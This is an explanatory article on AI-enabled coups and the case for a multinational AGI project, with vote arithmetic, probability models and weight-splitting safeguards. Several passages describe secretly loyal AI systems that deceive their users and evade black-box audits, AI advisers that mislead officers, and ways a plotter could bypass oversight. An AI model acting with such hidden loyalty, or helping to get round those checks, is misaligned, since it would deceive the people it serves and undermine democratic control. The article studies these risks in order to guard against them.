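# Multinational AGI Projects as Protection Against AI-Enabled Coups

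## What is an AI-enabled coup, and what is a multinational AGI project?

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group illegitimately seizes state power, relying on advanced AI in place of human supporters. No case is known. A multinational AGI project is an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee. None exists so far. Some researchers think such a project would protect against AI-enabled coups, because the other governments could try to stop a president or company head who wanted to misuse the technology.

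Much of the writing on both ideas comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by Forethought researchers Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the fullest account of the danger. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed design for a multinational project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Forethought published most of the series as work in progress and does not currently plan to continue this line of research. The designs are sketches, and MacAskill expects many of his specifics to be wrong.

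### The basic terms

MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks humans can do, at any level of expertise, and more cheaply than the humans who do them. He notes that this is a much higher bar than some people have in mind when they use the term.

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called its model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model or retrain it to behave differently. Much of the argument therefore depends on who holds the weights. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how an AI system should behave, and the developer then trains the system to follow it. A line in a model spec could determine whether a military robot obeys the law or the president when the two conflict.

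An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress happen in months or less. Centralisation means merging frontier AI development, the work on the most capable systems, into a single project. A government might do this for security reasons. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for an AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

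### Why coups have needed helpers

In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson divides coups into two main kinds. In a military coup, officers order troops to seize key buildings and declare a new government. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on the office, often gradually, by packing the courts and legislature with loyalists and changing the law. His main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Mature democracies have held up well against military coups but less well against executive coups.

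A tiny group can carry out the seizure itself. Davidson and colleagues cite sixty troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But coups still need many helpers, because everyone else with a gun has to stand aside. Davidson and colleagues draw on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* treats a military coup as an effort to create a shared expectation of success. Soldiers do not want to fight each other and want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that they have already won, and hope that nobody contradicts them. If the bluff works, a minority can take over an army that would have preferred the old government.

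After a military coup, the new rulers have to keep the country running. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back. An executive coup depends on other people for even longer, since officials may have to spend years carrying out orders they find distasteful. He thinks the United States would be hard for a would-be autocrat to take over because its military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too.

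Dictators still depend on helpers after they take power. The October 2026 essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* describes what scholars of autocracy call the loyalty-competence trade-off. The general who wins wars is also best placed to start a coup, so rulers appoint mediocre people they can trust, and the state is run badly as a result.

AI could remove the need for all these people if it could do their jobs. Davidson and colleagues assume AI systems that beat top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. They also assume that many copies would run at once, based on a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ computing operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.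 If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker. The range is wide almost entirely because no one knows how much computation a brain does, but even one million workers would be enough to staff a large civil service. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and worked around the clock would do thirty working days' work in one day.

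A plotter would not have to automate everything. Davidson guessed on AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. Singh's logic about soldiers standing aside would then apply to AI systems.

AI systems in late 2026 still fall short of the capabilities the report assumes, though the gap is smaller in hacking than in most other areas. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, from September 2026, describes an intrusion into nine Mexican government agencies in which the attacker gave AI models tasks and left them to work out the intermediate steps. But *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* points out that AI systems still need a small staff of engineers and data scientists. A ruler who automated the bureaucracy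 now would therefore still depend on some people, though fewer than before.

### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues name three things that would make a coup more likely once AI is capable enough: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

Singular loyalty means that developers openly build an AI system to obey one leader above any law or institution. Suppose tension with a rival power is rising and the military buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. In some situations the robots will then carry out an illegal order. The report does not claim that this would happen by default, and it predicts public pressure against it, especially for weapons. But it warns that leaders have ordinary reasons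 to want obedient systems and face less scrutiny in a crisis. Davidson adds on AXRP that programming military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief might be completely legal under current law.

Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. In the report's main example, a chief executive has replaced his engineers with AI systems that answer to him, and he tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successors, until some end up in military hardware. The report distinguishes this from a backdoor, where a rare input triggers a behaviour chosen in advance. A secretly loyal system would work for its real master flexibly and all the time, as a human spy does.

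The report described the deception that developers could then train into AI systems as basic and easy to discover. The evidence has since changed a little. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) presents the first test models with secret loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models from outside mostly missed the loyalty, though they did better once they knew whom the model served. Checks on the training data reliably found the poisoned samples. These loyalties were narrow and much weaker than the general secret loyalty described in the report.

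Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else has. For example, a government might centralise AI development and restrict the most dangerous capabilities, so that only the president and a handful of officials can use its best hacking tools. Unlike both kinds of loyalty, exclusive access is dangerous even if no army or ministry has deployed AI. A milder version already exists, since companies use their models internally for months before the public gets them. If AI progress sped up, a lead of months could become a very large gap in capability.

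AI systems loyal to one person, exclusive access to the best AI, and hidden loyalties reinforce each other. In one of the report's scenarios, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralised US project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and keeps the best AI adviser for himself. He uses both to build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system, and eventually the military's robots surround the White House.

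### Routes to power

The report describes five ways in which a seizure might go. Four of them run through military AI.

| Route | What happens | Who might try it | Does the state military already need to have deployed AI weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command of military AI | Autonomous weapons follow one person's orders, including orders to stage a coup | A head of state or senior officer | Yes |
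| Secretly loyal military AI | Weapons pass their tests and later act for someone outside the chain of command | Most likely the head of an AI project | Yes |
| Hacking of military AI | Someone with far better cyber tools disables part of an automated force and takes control of the rest | Anyone with exclusive access to those tools | Yes |
| Rapid secret build-up of force | AI designs new weapons and robots make them, with no workers who could raise the alarm | A head of state or military official who abuses procurement, or a company head with a near-monopoly on AI | No |
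| Conventional or executive coup with AI help | AI supplies strategy, propaganda, surveillance and legal loopholes | A head of state or a group of officers | No |

Davidson and colleagues argue that one AI project might end up designing most of a country's military systems and reusing the same software in all of them, so that a few flaws would leave most of the force open to hacking. The secret build-up seems to require the most advanced technology, because weapons have to be made in factories, which are hard to hide. The last route requires the least, because it needs no robots and speeds up something that heads of state already do. It also covers military coups. In one scenario, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the armed forces consult. Like a captured radio station, the adviser tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support, but it does so in a separate conversation with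 each person.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar list of ways to take over an automated military: political subversion, backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and cyber-warfare. It refers readers to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for more, so the agreement is weak independent support. Davidson and colleagues do not say that their five routes are the only ones. They leave out, for instance, a company that grows faster than the rest of the economy until it has legally bought most of the country.

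According to the report, the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state, and military officials. All three groups have, or would have, some authority over powerful AI and a respectable reason to ask for more. The report makes no claim about how many of them would want to seize power, and it describes the most plausible plotter as someone who starts out with more moderate aims. The notes to a podcast interview with Davidson, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, put the likelihood of such a coup at about 10% over the next thirty years. That figure is a judgement, since there are no past cases to count.

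Davidson and colleagues think rapid AI development could make the country with the most advanced AI so dominant that anyone who seized power there in a coup would effectively control every other country as well. Other governments therefore have a stake in who commands the leading project, even if they take no part in it.

### What a multinational AGI project is

MacAskill uses the term "international AGI project" and focuses on coalitions of democratic countries that include the United States. The lead government in such a project is the member with the most votes, computing power and territory, which in nearly all proposals is the United States. The partner governments are the other members, whose consent or oversight should constrain the lead government.

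Proposals for a multinational AGI project have often taken the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) instead proposes Intelsat, the organisation that several governments founded to own and run a global satellite network. It argues that Intelsat is a better model because AGI will mostly have commercial uses.

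A multinational project is not necessarily a centralised one. Several governments could share one AGI project while rival companies continued with theirs, and a single government could centralise all development without sharing control. MacAskill's project is both multinational and centralised, because several governments share control and members ban frontier training anywhere else. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. The most detailed multinational proposal therefore includes a feature that the main report on coups warns against, and the partner governments would have to offset the risk it adds.

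Whether they could depends on what kind of oversight they have. "Oversight" can mean at least four things, and a government might have any one of them without the others.

A government might have information about how capable the models are, what the model spec says and what the computers are doing. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to share all of this. A government that has only information can protest or warn others.

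A member country might have access to the models, usually through an API, which lets a customer send requests to a model on someone else's machines. Whoever runs the machines can cut off this access. Davidson and colleagues suggest that officials from trusted foreign governments could be among those who get the same access as the head of state, at least to skills like strategy and persuasion, if developers do not release these to the public.

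In MacAskill's design, the United States has 52% of the votes and can settle most matters alone, but it needs wide agreement for some decisions, such as changing the fundamentals of the model spec. Votes bind the lead government only as long as the people operating the computers respect the results.

A partner might also have physical custody of weights or machines. MacAskill suggests spreading data centres across the founding members, giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches, and splitting the encrypted weights so that no country can run the model from its own piece. He intends the kill switches and encryption to guard against the United States breaking the agreement and taking over the data centres once AGI exists.

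## Why would sharing authority among governments make a seizure harder?

A president who wanted to turn a national AGI project against his own country would mainly need the people who work for him to cooperate. In a multinational project, he would also need several foreign leaders to agree, or a way to keep them from finding out or stopping him. Supporters of such a project expect most foreign leaders would refuse.

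### Who makes the argument, and how firmly

The argument appears mainly in texts that Forethought researchers published between December 2024 and January 2026. Their confidence in it varies a good deal.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson guess, with great uncertainty, that centralising AGI development would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They consider designing a single project with checks and balances, but they had not seen a plan that came close to explaining what would stop the project from ignoring those checks once it had huge amounts of power.

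In their April 2025 report on coups, Davidson and colleagues include foreign governments as one safeguard among many. They list four ways to spread authority over AI. AI projects could have strong independent boards and employees who keep some influence. Several companies could share the industry. Contracts between companies and governments could let each side veto dangerous projects. Countries could sign an agreement like the wartime Quebec Agreement on nuclear weapons, or support AI development and chip production in more than one place. They call the contracts "particularly promising" because they would be fairly easy to set up and would address a significant part of the risk. They make no similar claim about international agreements.

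The report's other references to foreign governments are also hedged. It says AI developers must share information with many of their own employees and with officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies, but with allied countries only "where possible". If a government centralises AI development, the report recommends that legislative committees and courts oversee the project, and "ideally" allied nations as well. So it supports foreign oversight as a useful extra, which is much weaker than recommending a multinational project.

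In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar consider the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government. They argue that a private company would be the least likely to get that far, because its own government could monitor it and take it over by force. A government project has no such authority above it. They would therefore have several governments share control, so that "even if one government becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose this."

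They say they hold these conclusions weakly. They argue only that the world-government scenario makes a multinational project more desirable than it would otherwise be, and they leave open whether it is desirable overall. In a footnote, they accept that pushing for government-led development might concentrate power, since governments face fewer checks than companies.

MacAskill's companion note, published by Forethought, contains the detailed design and goes further. He tentatively thinks that a multinational project is the best feasible way to govern the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the note's ranked list of aims, keeping superintelligence out of any single country's control comes third, after political feasibility and at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. But he thinks most of the gains would come from just the monopoly and limits on the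 leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

He has since become less sure. In a footnote to the version that Forethought posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says he now thinks an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is more likely to be fairly muted. He also thinks companies are more likely to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, for ordinary commercial reasons. A muted explosion would make foreign oversight less important, because the first AGI project would be less likely to become a world government, but neither point is an objection to oversight itself.

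MacAskill defended the idea in a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Wiblin asked whether a US-led project with no competitors was a perfect set-up for a power grab. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension" and called this his main worry about multilateral projects. But he thinks that if a multinational project is ever under consideration, the likely alternative is a project run by the United States alone, which worries him a lot more.

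These texts provide little independent support for one another because Hadshar co-wrote three of them and Davidson co-wrote two, both of which MacAskill commented on in draft.

### The argument step by step

None of these authors lays out the argument as a list of premises. Pieced together from their texts, it looks like this:

1. Anyone who wants to use AGI to seize power needs something that the AGI project controls, such as the model weights, a compliant model spec or sole use of the best systems.
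2. If one government runs the project, its leader can get these things without asking anyone outside his own country.
3. If several governments share authority over the project, he needs some of the other leaders to agree.
4. Those leaders will usually refuse, because most of them do not want autocracy and all of them would lose power to him.
5. If they refuse, he has no other way to get what he needs.

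If all five premises hold, a seizure is less likely when several governments share authority than when one government has it all.

MacAskill and Hadshar focus on why foreign leaders would refuse to support a seizure and say much less about whether their refusal would stop it. Refusing achieves nothing if the president can order the staff of a data centre in his own country to carry on.

The claim that a plotter needs something from the AGI project is also weaker for some kinds of coup than for others. It fits a secret build-up of robot weapons very well, because that seems to require the most advanced AI. But an executive coup might need only propaganda, surveillance and legal advice from AI systems already on sale, and partner governments would have little say over those systems.

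In *AGI and World Government*, MacAskill and Hadshar worry that the project itself could become autocratic and then rule everyone. A separate danger is that the president of a member country could seize power at home while leaving the coalition formally intact. The other members' leaders would not have to become autocrats or even approve, because he would need only enough of the project's AI to overcome his own opponents.

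### What the partner governments would add

Most obviously, a plotter would need more people to agree. This matters especially if the plotter wants an AI that is loyal to a single leader. Under the draft treaty that Forethought published with MacAskill's design, the United States could not set the basic constraints on the model spec alone, and MacAskill suggests that these constraints should rule out loyalty to any one country or person. He told Wiblin that all the member countries would have an interest in an AI that refuses to help someone turn the United States into an autocracy. If a president attempted a coup without the partners' knowledge, the AI could still stop it by refusing to help. This protection would fail if someone retrained a copy of the model to remove the refusal, or had given the model a secret loyalty before deployment.

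MacAskill also expects partners to insist on checks like this, because each country will fear that the others could use AGI to dominate it. Before AGI exists, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have some leverage, because they are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips and could threaten to withhold equipment or sell it to China. MacAskill suggests that other democracies form a group before they negotiate with the United States, so that they have more bargaining power. Davidson and colleagues add that even very powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against coups while nobody knows who would be in a position to carry one out.

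Relying on this fear has two problems. First, the partners would mainly be afraid of American domination, which could happen even under a president who governs democratically. They might settle for a promise that the project will respect their sovereignty and take less interest in what happens to American courts. Second, they do have a reason to care about the courts, since whoever seized the leading country might end up controlling their countries too, but it takes some foresight to act on that reason while the president is still a friendly ally.

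The other problem is that the United States has to accept its partners' terms. MacAskill argues that it might, partly because his plan would give other countries influence over only a small number of decisions, which Forethought's introduction to the series describes as the core idea. He concedes that the United States plausibly would not let its partners switch off data centres. Weaker checks would be easier for the United States to accept, but a president could also get round them more easily later.

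The argument also relies on MacAskill's view that few democratic leaders want to rule as autocrats. If so, the median leader in a group is much less likely to want autocracy than one picked at random. For example, if nine leaders have one vote each, and each has an independent 20% chance of wanting autocracy, the chance that a majority wants it is about 2%. But this works only if the votes are roughly equal, and in MacAskill's design the American vote alone settles ordinary questions, whatever the other leaders want.

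MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of the public, though not of leaders, in 24 countries, in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries they consider most likely to join a multinational project, the figure was 31%. They use the difference to argue for a coalition of democracies over a project that includes every country. The difference supports that comparison, but 31% is still nearly a third of the population, so a leader who moved towards autocracy in one of those countries would have many sympathisers.

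Foreign officials might also notice an attempt that people at home missed or were too frightened to report. Davidson and colleagues suggest configuring AI systems to alert independent parties if someone asks for help with a coup. A president can often dismiss or promote the officials in his own country who would receive such a warning, but he can't dismiss a Canadian official, although he might be able to bar her from the building.

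Giving partner governments access to the project's AI could prevent one person from having exclusive use of it. A partner with an equally good AI strategist could more easily work out what a president was trying to do. However, Davidson and colleagues do not want AI developers to share military capabilities widely, and would instead have several government bodies oversee those capabilities. Foreign access would therefore do the least to prevent exclusive use of military AI.

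Shared access also has a weakness when everyone depends on the same project. If someone inside the project had trained a secret loyalty into its AI, the partners' copies might have it too. Davidson and colleagues warn that the AI systems checking a centralised project for secret loyalties might have such loyalties themselves. Rival developers could check one another's systems, but MacAskill's plan would stop them from training frontier models.

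Countries that become partners also give up some of the pressure they could apply from outside in exchange for authority inside the project. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that countries outside a US-only project could threaten war, or restrict the supply of equipment for making chips, to get access to the weights. They think outsiders would be somewhat less able to restrain a multinational project, because it would have greater military power, could contain the entire chip supply chain and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. If the partners' authority turned out to be worthless once AGI existed, the world could be worse protected than if they had stayed out. A member could still leave and stop its exports, but by then the project might have all the chips it needed.

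### How much would extra governments reduce the risk?

MacAskill and Hadshar give a rough estimate of the benefit of sharing authority, using what they call a very simplified model, in a footnote to the version that Forethought posted on LessWrong. They assume a 20% chance that, at any one time, a democracy's leader has authoritarian impulses or is even a malevolent figure like Stalin or Mao. They cite no data for this number.

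Suppose there is a 20% chance that a leader in sole charge of the AGI project would try to make it autocratic. If n leaders would all have to cooperate, the chance falls to 0.2ⁿ, which is 4% for two leaders, 0.8% for three and 0.16% for four. On these assumptions, moving from one leader to four makes an autocratic project 125 times less likely.

In the model, n is the number of countries that would need to coordinate to make the coalition autocratic, not the number of members. A project with twenty members has an n of one if a single member can act alone. In MacAskill's design, the United States can make most decisions alone, so the modeled risk for those decisions is 20%, the same as if the project had no partners.

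The risk also depends on whether the plotter needs particular leaders or can choose among them. The 0.16% figure is right if four specific leaders each have a veto. But MacAskill and Hadshar name eight likely members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Suppose an American president needs the support of any three of the other seven leaders. If every leader has a 20% chance of autocratic aims, the chance that the president and at least three of the others have them is about 3%, nearly twenty times the figure for four specific leaders.

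The model treats wanting autocracy as the same as being willing to help with a seizure, which could make the estimate too high or too low. A prime minister with autocratic ambitions might be especially unlikely to help an American president gain power over the whole world, since he would be giving up his own. A committed democrat might agree to a dangerous change because she was deceived, because she needed American troops to protect her country, or because the president described it as an emergency measure against China. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that the most plausible plotter begins with more moderate aims, which foreign leaders might well support.

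MacAskill and Hadshar's 20% figure also describes a single moment, but the project would last for years. MacAskill's draft treaty would stay in force until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came sooner, and several presidents could hold office in that time. If each independently had a 20% chance of having autocratic aims, the chance that at least one of three did would be about 49%. This makes control by one government look riskier, but it also means the partners would have to remain willing and able to resist through several changes of government, including their own.

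### What if leaders turn autocratic at the same time?

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the leaders' aims are independent, and they may not be. A war or an economic crisis can strengthen would-be autocrats in several countries at once, and the arrival of AGI could itself be a crisis for every member. Political movements also copy each other across borders.

MacAskill and Hadshar do not calculate what this would do to their result. The numbers here are invented, and serve only to show how large the effect could be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is in a bad period, when each leader has a 65% chance of autocratic aims. In the other 90% of cases each leader has a 15% chance. The average is still 20%, because 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.2. But the chance that four leaders all have autocratic aims is now

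0.1 × 0.65⁴ + 0.9 × 0.15⁴ ≈ 1.8%.

That is about eleven times 0.16%, and nearly all of it comes from the bad periods. It is still much lower than 20%, so the partners would help a good deal even here. Requiring one more leader to agree cuts the risk by four fifths when leaders are independent, but by only about a third in a bad period, because the additional leader probably has the same aims as the others.

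MacAskill told Wiblin that even with only five countries, it becomes unlikely that all of them end up authoritarian. In this example, the chance for five leaders is about 1.2%. That low chance offers little reassurance if one president can act without the other four, because that president does not need them to become authoritarian.

### What if a leader can get round the partners?

The model in the footnote assumes that a refusal always prevents a seizure. To relax this assumption, let b be the chance of bypass, meaning the probability that someone gets what a seizure needs even though the partner governments refuse or are not told. Let p be the probability that any one leader has autocratic aims, and assume again that each leader's aims are independent of the others'. The plotter is the head of the lead government, and he needs n − 1 partners to agree.

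The plotter has to have autocratic aims in the first place, which has probability p. Then there are two ways for him to succeed. All the necessary partners might share his aims, with probability pⁿ⁻¹. If at least one does not, he can still succeed by going round them, with probability b. The total risk is

p × [pⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − pⁿ⁻¹) × b].

This reduces to MacAskill and Hadshar's pⁿ when b is zero, and to p when b is one, however many partners there are. With p at 20% and n at four, the risk is about 2.1% if b is 0.1 and about 10.1% if b is 0.5. These values of b are also invented, because nobody has a sound way to measure it.

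| Leaders who must agree (n) | Independent leaders, no bypass | Correlated leaders, no bypass | Independent leaders, b = 0.1 | Independent leaders, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 8 | Under 0.001% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

The first one or two partners reduce the risk substantially if they are hard to bypass. Requiring the consent of more partners adds almost no protection, because a plotter who cannot persuade three foreign leaders will try to bypass them instead. If b, the chance that a bypass succeeds, is 0.5, raising the number of leaders (n) from four to eight reduces the risk only from 10.1% to 10.0%. Keeping n at four and reducing b to 0.4 lowers the risk to 8.1%. To get it below 1% with four leaders, b would have to be no more than about 0.04, so the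 partners would have to stop more than 95% of attempts to bypass them.

Once three or four governments have to agree, the risk is roughly p times b. Requiring more signatures increases n, which soon stops helping. Partners reduce b if they can spot an attempt, use the same AI or physically prevent its misuse. They may also reduce p. Davidson and colleagues suggest that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so a president who expected to fail might never try.

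New members could also raise or lower b. Each one brings officials who might notice something wrong. But MacAskill lists weaker information security as a possible drawback of involving more actors, and someone who can steal the weights needs no one's consent. If four more members raised b from 0.1 to 0.12, the risk would rise from 2.1% to 2.4%, even though twice as many leaders would have to agree.

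The plotter could also be the chief executive of the company that builds the AGI, who would not ask foreign leaders for permission. Neither the 20% assumption nor the number of governments is relevant to him. His chance of success depends on whether he can evade everyone who is supposed to be watching, which is why Davidson and colleagues want security measures that work against even the most senior insiders.

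A multinational project would therefore protect against coups mainly by making it hard to bypass the partner governments, and adding a fourth or fifth partner matters much less than how strong the first few are. Bypassing them is easier if a plotter can prepare in secret, because a government can't veto a plan it doesn't know about. It is also easier if AI improves so quickly that the coup is over before the partners agree on a response, or if the plotter already has access to the weights and computers and can use them without winning a vote.

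## What powers would partner governments hold?

Partner governments can stop a president only with powers that he cannot easily take away or ignore. MacAskill's design for "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organisation and published by Forethought in January 2026, is detailed enough to check what those powers would be. Its appendix contains a plain-English draft treaty with different voting rules from the main text, and only one set of rules gives the partners a veto.

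### Members and shares

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply chain for advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, another essential supplier, to make China more likely to join. Other countries and large companies could join later.

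Members buy equity in the project, and votes follow equity.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries yes, companies and individuals no |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it has neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. Countries in good standing share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so non-members probably would not vote with their equity, but the treaty has no clause on this.

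MacAskill gives the United States a majority because he doubts that it would join on other terms. He also wants a board of governors, with a seat for every country that contributed more than 1% of the investment. The eight smaller founders would share 15% of the equity, an average of just under 2% each. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would fall well below 1% and have no seat.

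### The vote arithmetic

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. The other countries together have at most 48% of the vote, so the United States can make these decisions alone, and the others cannot pass anything without it. The United States could therefore misuse the project without any other country's cooperation.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States has 52%. The other eight founders have 15% between them, which brings the total to 67%, a third of a point more than necessary. If only the founders vote, any founder with more than a third of a point can therefore block a decision, so as many as nine founders, including the United States, could have a veto.

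These vetoes disappear once other countries buy equity. The draft treaty sets no limit on how much one country can buy, and it invites China to join. If China bought 15 points, two leaders, the American and the Chinese, could pass a major decision even if all eight other founders voted against it.

MacAskill's main text prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. The United States would have to persuade at least five other founders, however much equity anyone else had bought, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty omits this requirement. MacAskill does not explain why, but he describes the draft as work in progress, so the omission may be a slip.

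Without the founders' test, the result depends on how the project counts equity that carries no votes. Suppose companies buy all of the 23% on offer, and the two-thirds rule applies only to equity that can vote. That leaves 77 points, of which the United States has 52:

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%.

That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could pass major decisions alone. Other countries would need to own more than one of the 23 points to take this power away. If non-members in good standing cannot vote either, the American share rises to 52 ÷ 67, or 77.6%, and other countries would need to own more than 11 points.

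The United States could have two-thirds of the votes on the first day, even if companies buy nothing. Unsold equity has no votes, just like equity held by companies, and MacAskill wants to sell the 23% in stages. Amending the treaty is itself a major decision, so a president could use those votes to rewrite the rules before any other buyers arrived.

| Decision and rule | Whom the United States must persuade | n |
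|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | Nobody | 1 |
| Major decision, main text | At least five other founders, plus anyone else it needs to reach two-thirds of the votes | At least 6 |
| Major decision, draft treaty, all equity counts but only founders vote | All eight other founders, apart from any with a third of a point or less | Up to 9 |
| Major decision, draft treaty, one other country has bought 15 points | That country | 2 |
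| Major decision, draft treaty, only voting equity counts and companies own the 23% | Nobody | 1 |

Putting the founders' test into the treaty would remove most of this uncertainty. Even with two-thirds of the votes, the United States would still need five other founders to agree. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also recommends fixing each country's voting power in advance, because if votes grew with population, a country could gain them by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens. Selling votes in stages does not fit well with that advice.

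### Which decisions the partners could block

The main text gives three examples of major decisions: the fundamental aspects of the model spec, the release of model weights, and deployment. The draft treaty has a longer list:

- which company receives the contract to develop AGI
- constraints on the model spec
- when to deploy a model
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- when to release a model's weights
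- whether to exclude a country or company that wants to join and accepts the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

Two-thirds of the votes must also approve a responsible scaling policy, which sets out the safety measures a developer must take as its models become more capable.

The partners' power over the model spec is probably the most useful protection against coups on this list, but it only lets them block changes. The United States has a veto too, so it could stop them from closing a loophole in the first spec. The partners therefore have most of their bargaining power before the first spec is agreed.

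The American veto also covers enforcement. The draft treaty promises countries in good standing that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty "or to persecute people on its own soil". This might cover some of what a president would do in a coup at home, although the clause does not make clear whose soil it means. But enforcement is a major decision, and the other members cannot reach the required two-thirds without the United States, so a president accused of breaking the treaty could block any penalty under it.

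The list omits some of the decisions most relevant to a coup. It does not cover appointments, so the United States could choose the project's director and security chief by itself. The treaty also does not restrict who may use the best models inside the project or how the project divides its computing power. Davidson and colleagues warn about all three in their report on coups. In their scenario, the project head, Dr Reeves, exploits his control over staff and access. A plotter could also use a large share of the computing power for a secret purpose.

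The treaty does not define "deploy." If giving a model to the project's own staff counts as deployment, the partners would have to approve it. If only release to customers counts, a president could have sole access for months to a model that the partners had never approved.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes stricter oversight for a purely American project. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject key steps, particularly training new models and expanding what AI systems have permission to do. She also recommends detailed plans for responding to an attempted power grab inside the project. MacAskill's partner governments would not control training or AI permissions, but a president might find it easier to pressure Hastings-Woodhouse's board because it would have no foreign members. The two ideas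 are compatible, and foreign governments could ask for seats on such a board.

Another gap concerns AI that members develop outside the project. Members may not train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approves and they accept oversight, which is meant to show that the model will not be able to automate much of AI research. Approval is not on the list of major decisions, so as the treaty stands, the United States could use its own majority to approve a large model for its own armed forces, provided that the model could not automate much of AI research. A model that commands drones would not need that ability. The project may also change the threshold, which also appears to be an ordinary decision.

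Adding these matters to the list would be easy to draft, but it would weaken MacAskill's case that the United States might join. His case relies on the partners having a say in only a few decisions, and appointments and computing power are a large part of what the US government would want to control.

### What splitting the weights would achieve

MacAskill's first physical safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders must agree to decrypt them. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard method for dividing a secret so that a minimum number of people must cooperate to recover it.

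The project would most likely divide the short key that decrypts the weights, since the weights are an enormous file. Suppose the key is the number 5, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x. One country receives the point (1, 8), another (2, 11) and the last (3, 14). Any two can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 5. A country with only its own point can draw lines through it that cross the axis anywhere, so it learns nothing about the key.

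Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. A system that requires six countries out of nine replaces the line with a curve whose equation goes up to x⁵, because it takes at least six points to determine such a curve.

Requiring several founding governments to decrypt a model together works well for weights in storage. If the project built a model that seemed too dangerous to use, it could encrypt the weights and delete every other copy. An American president would then need the cooperation of five other founding governments to recover the model, even if the encrypted file were in Virginia.

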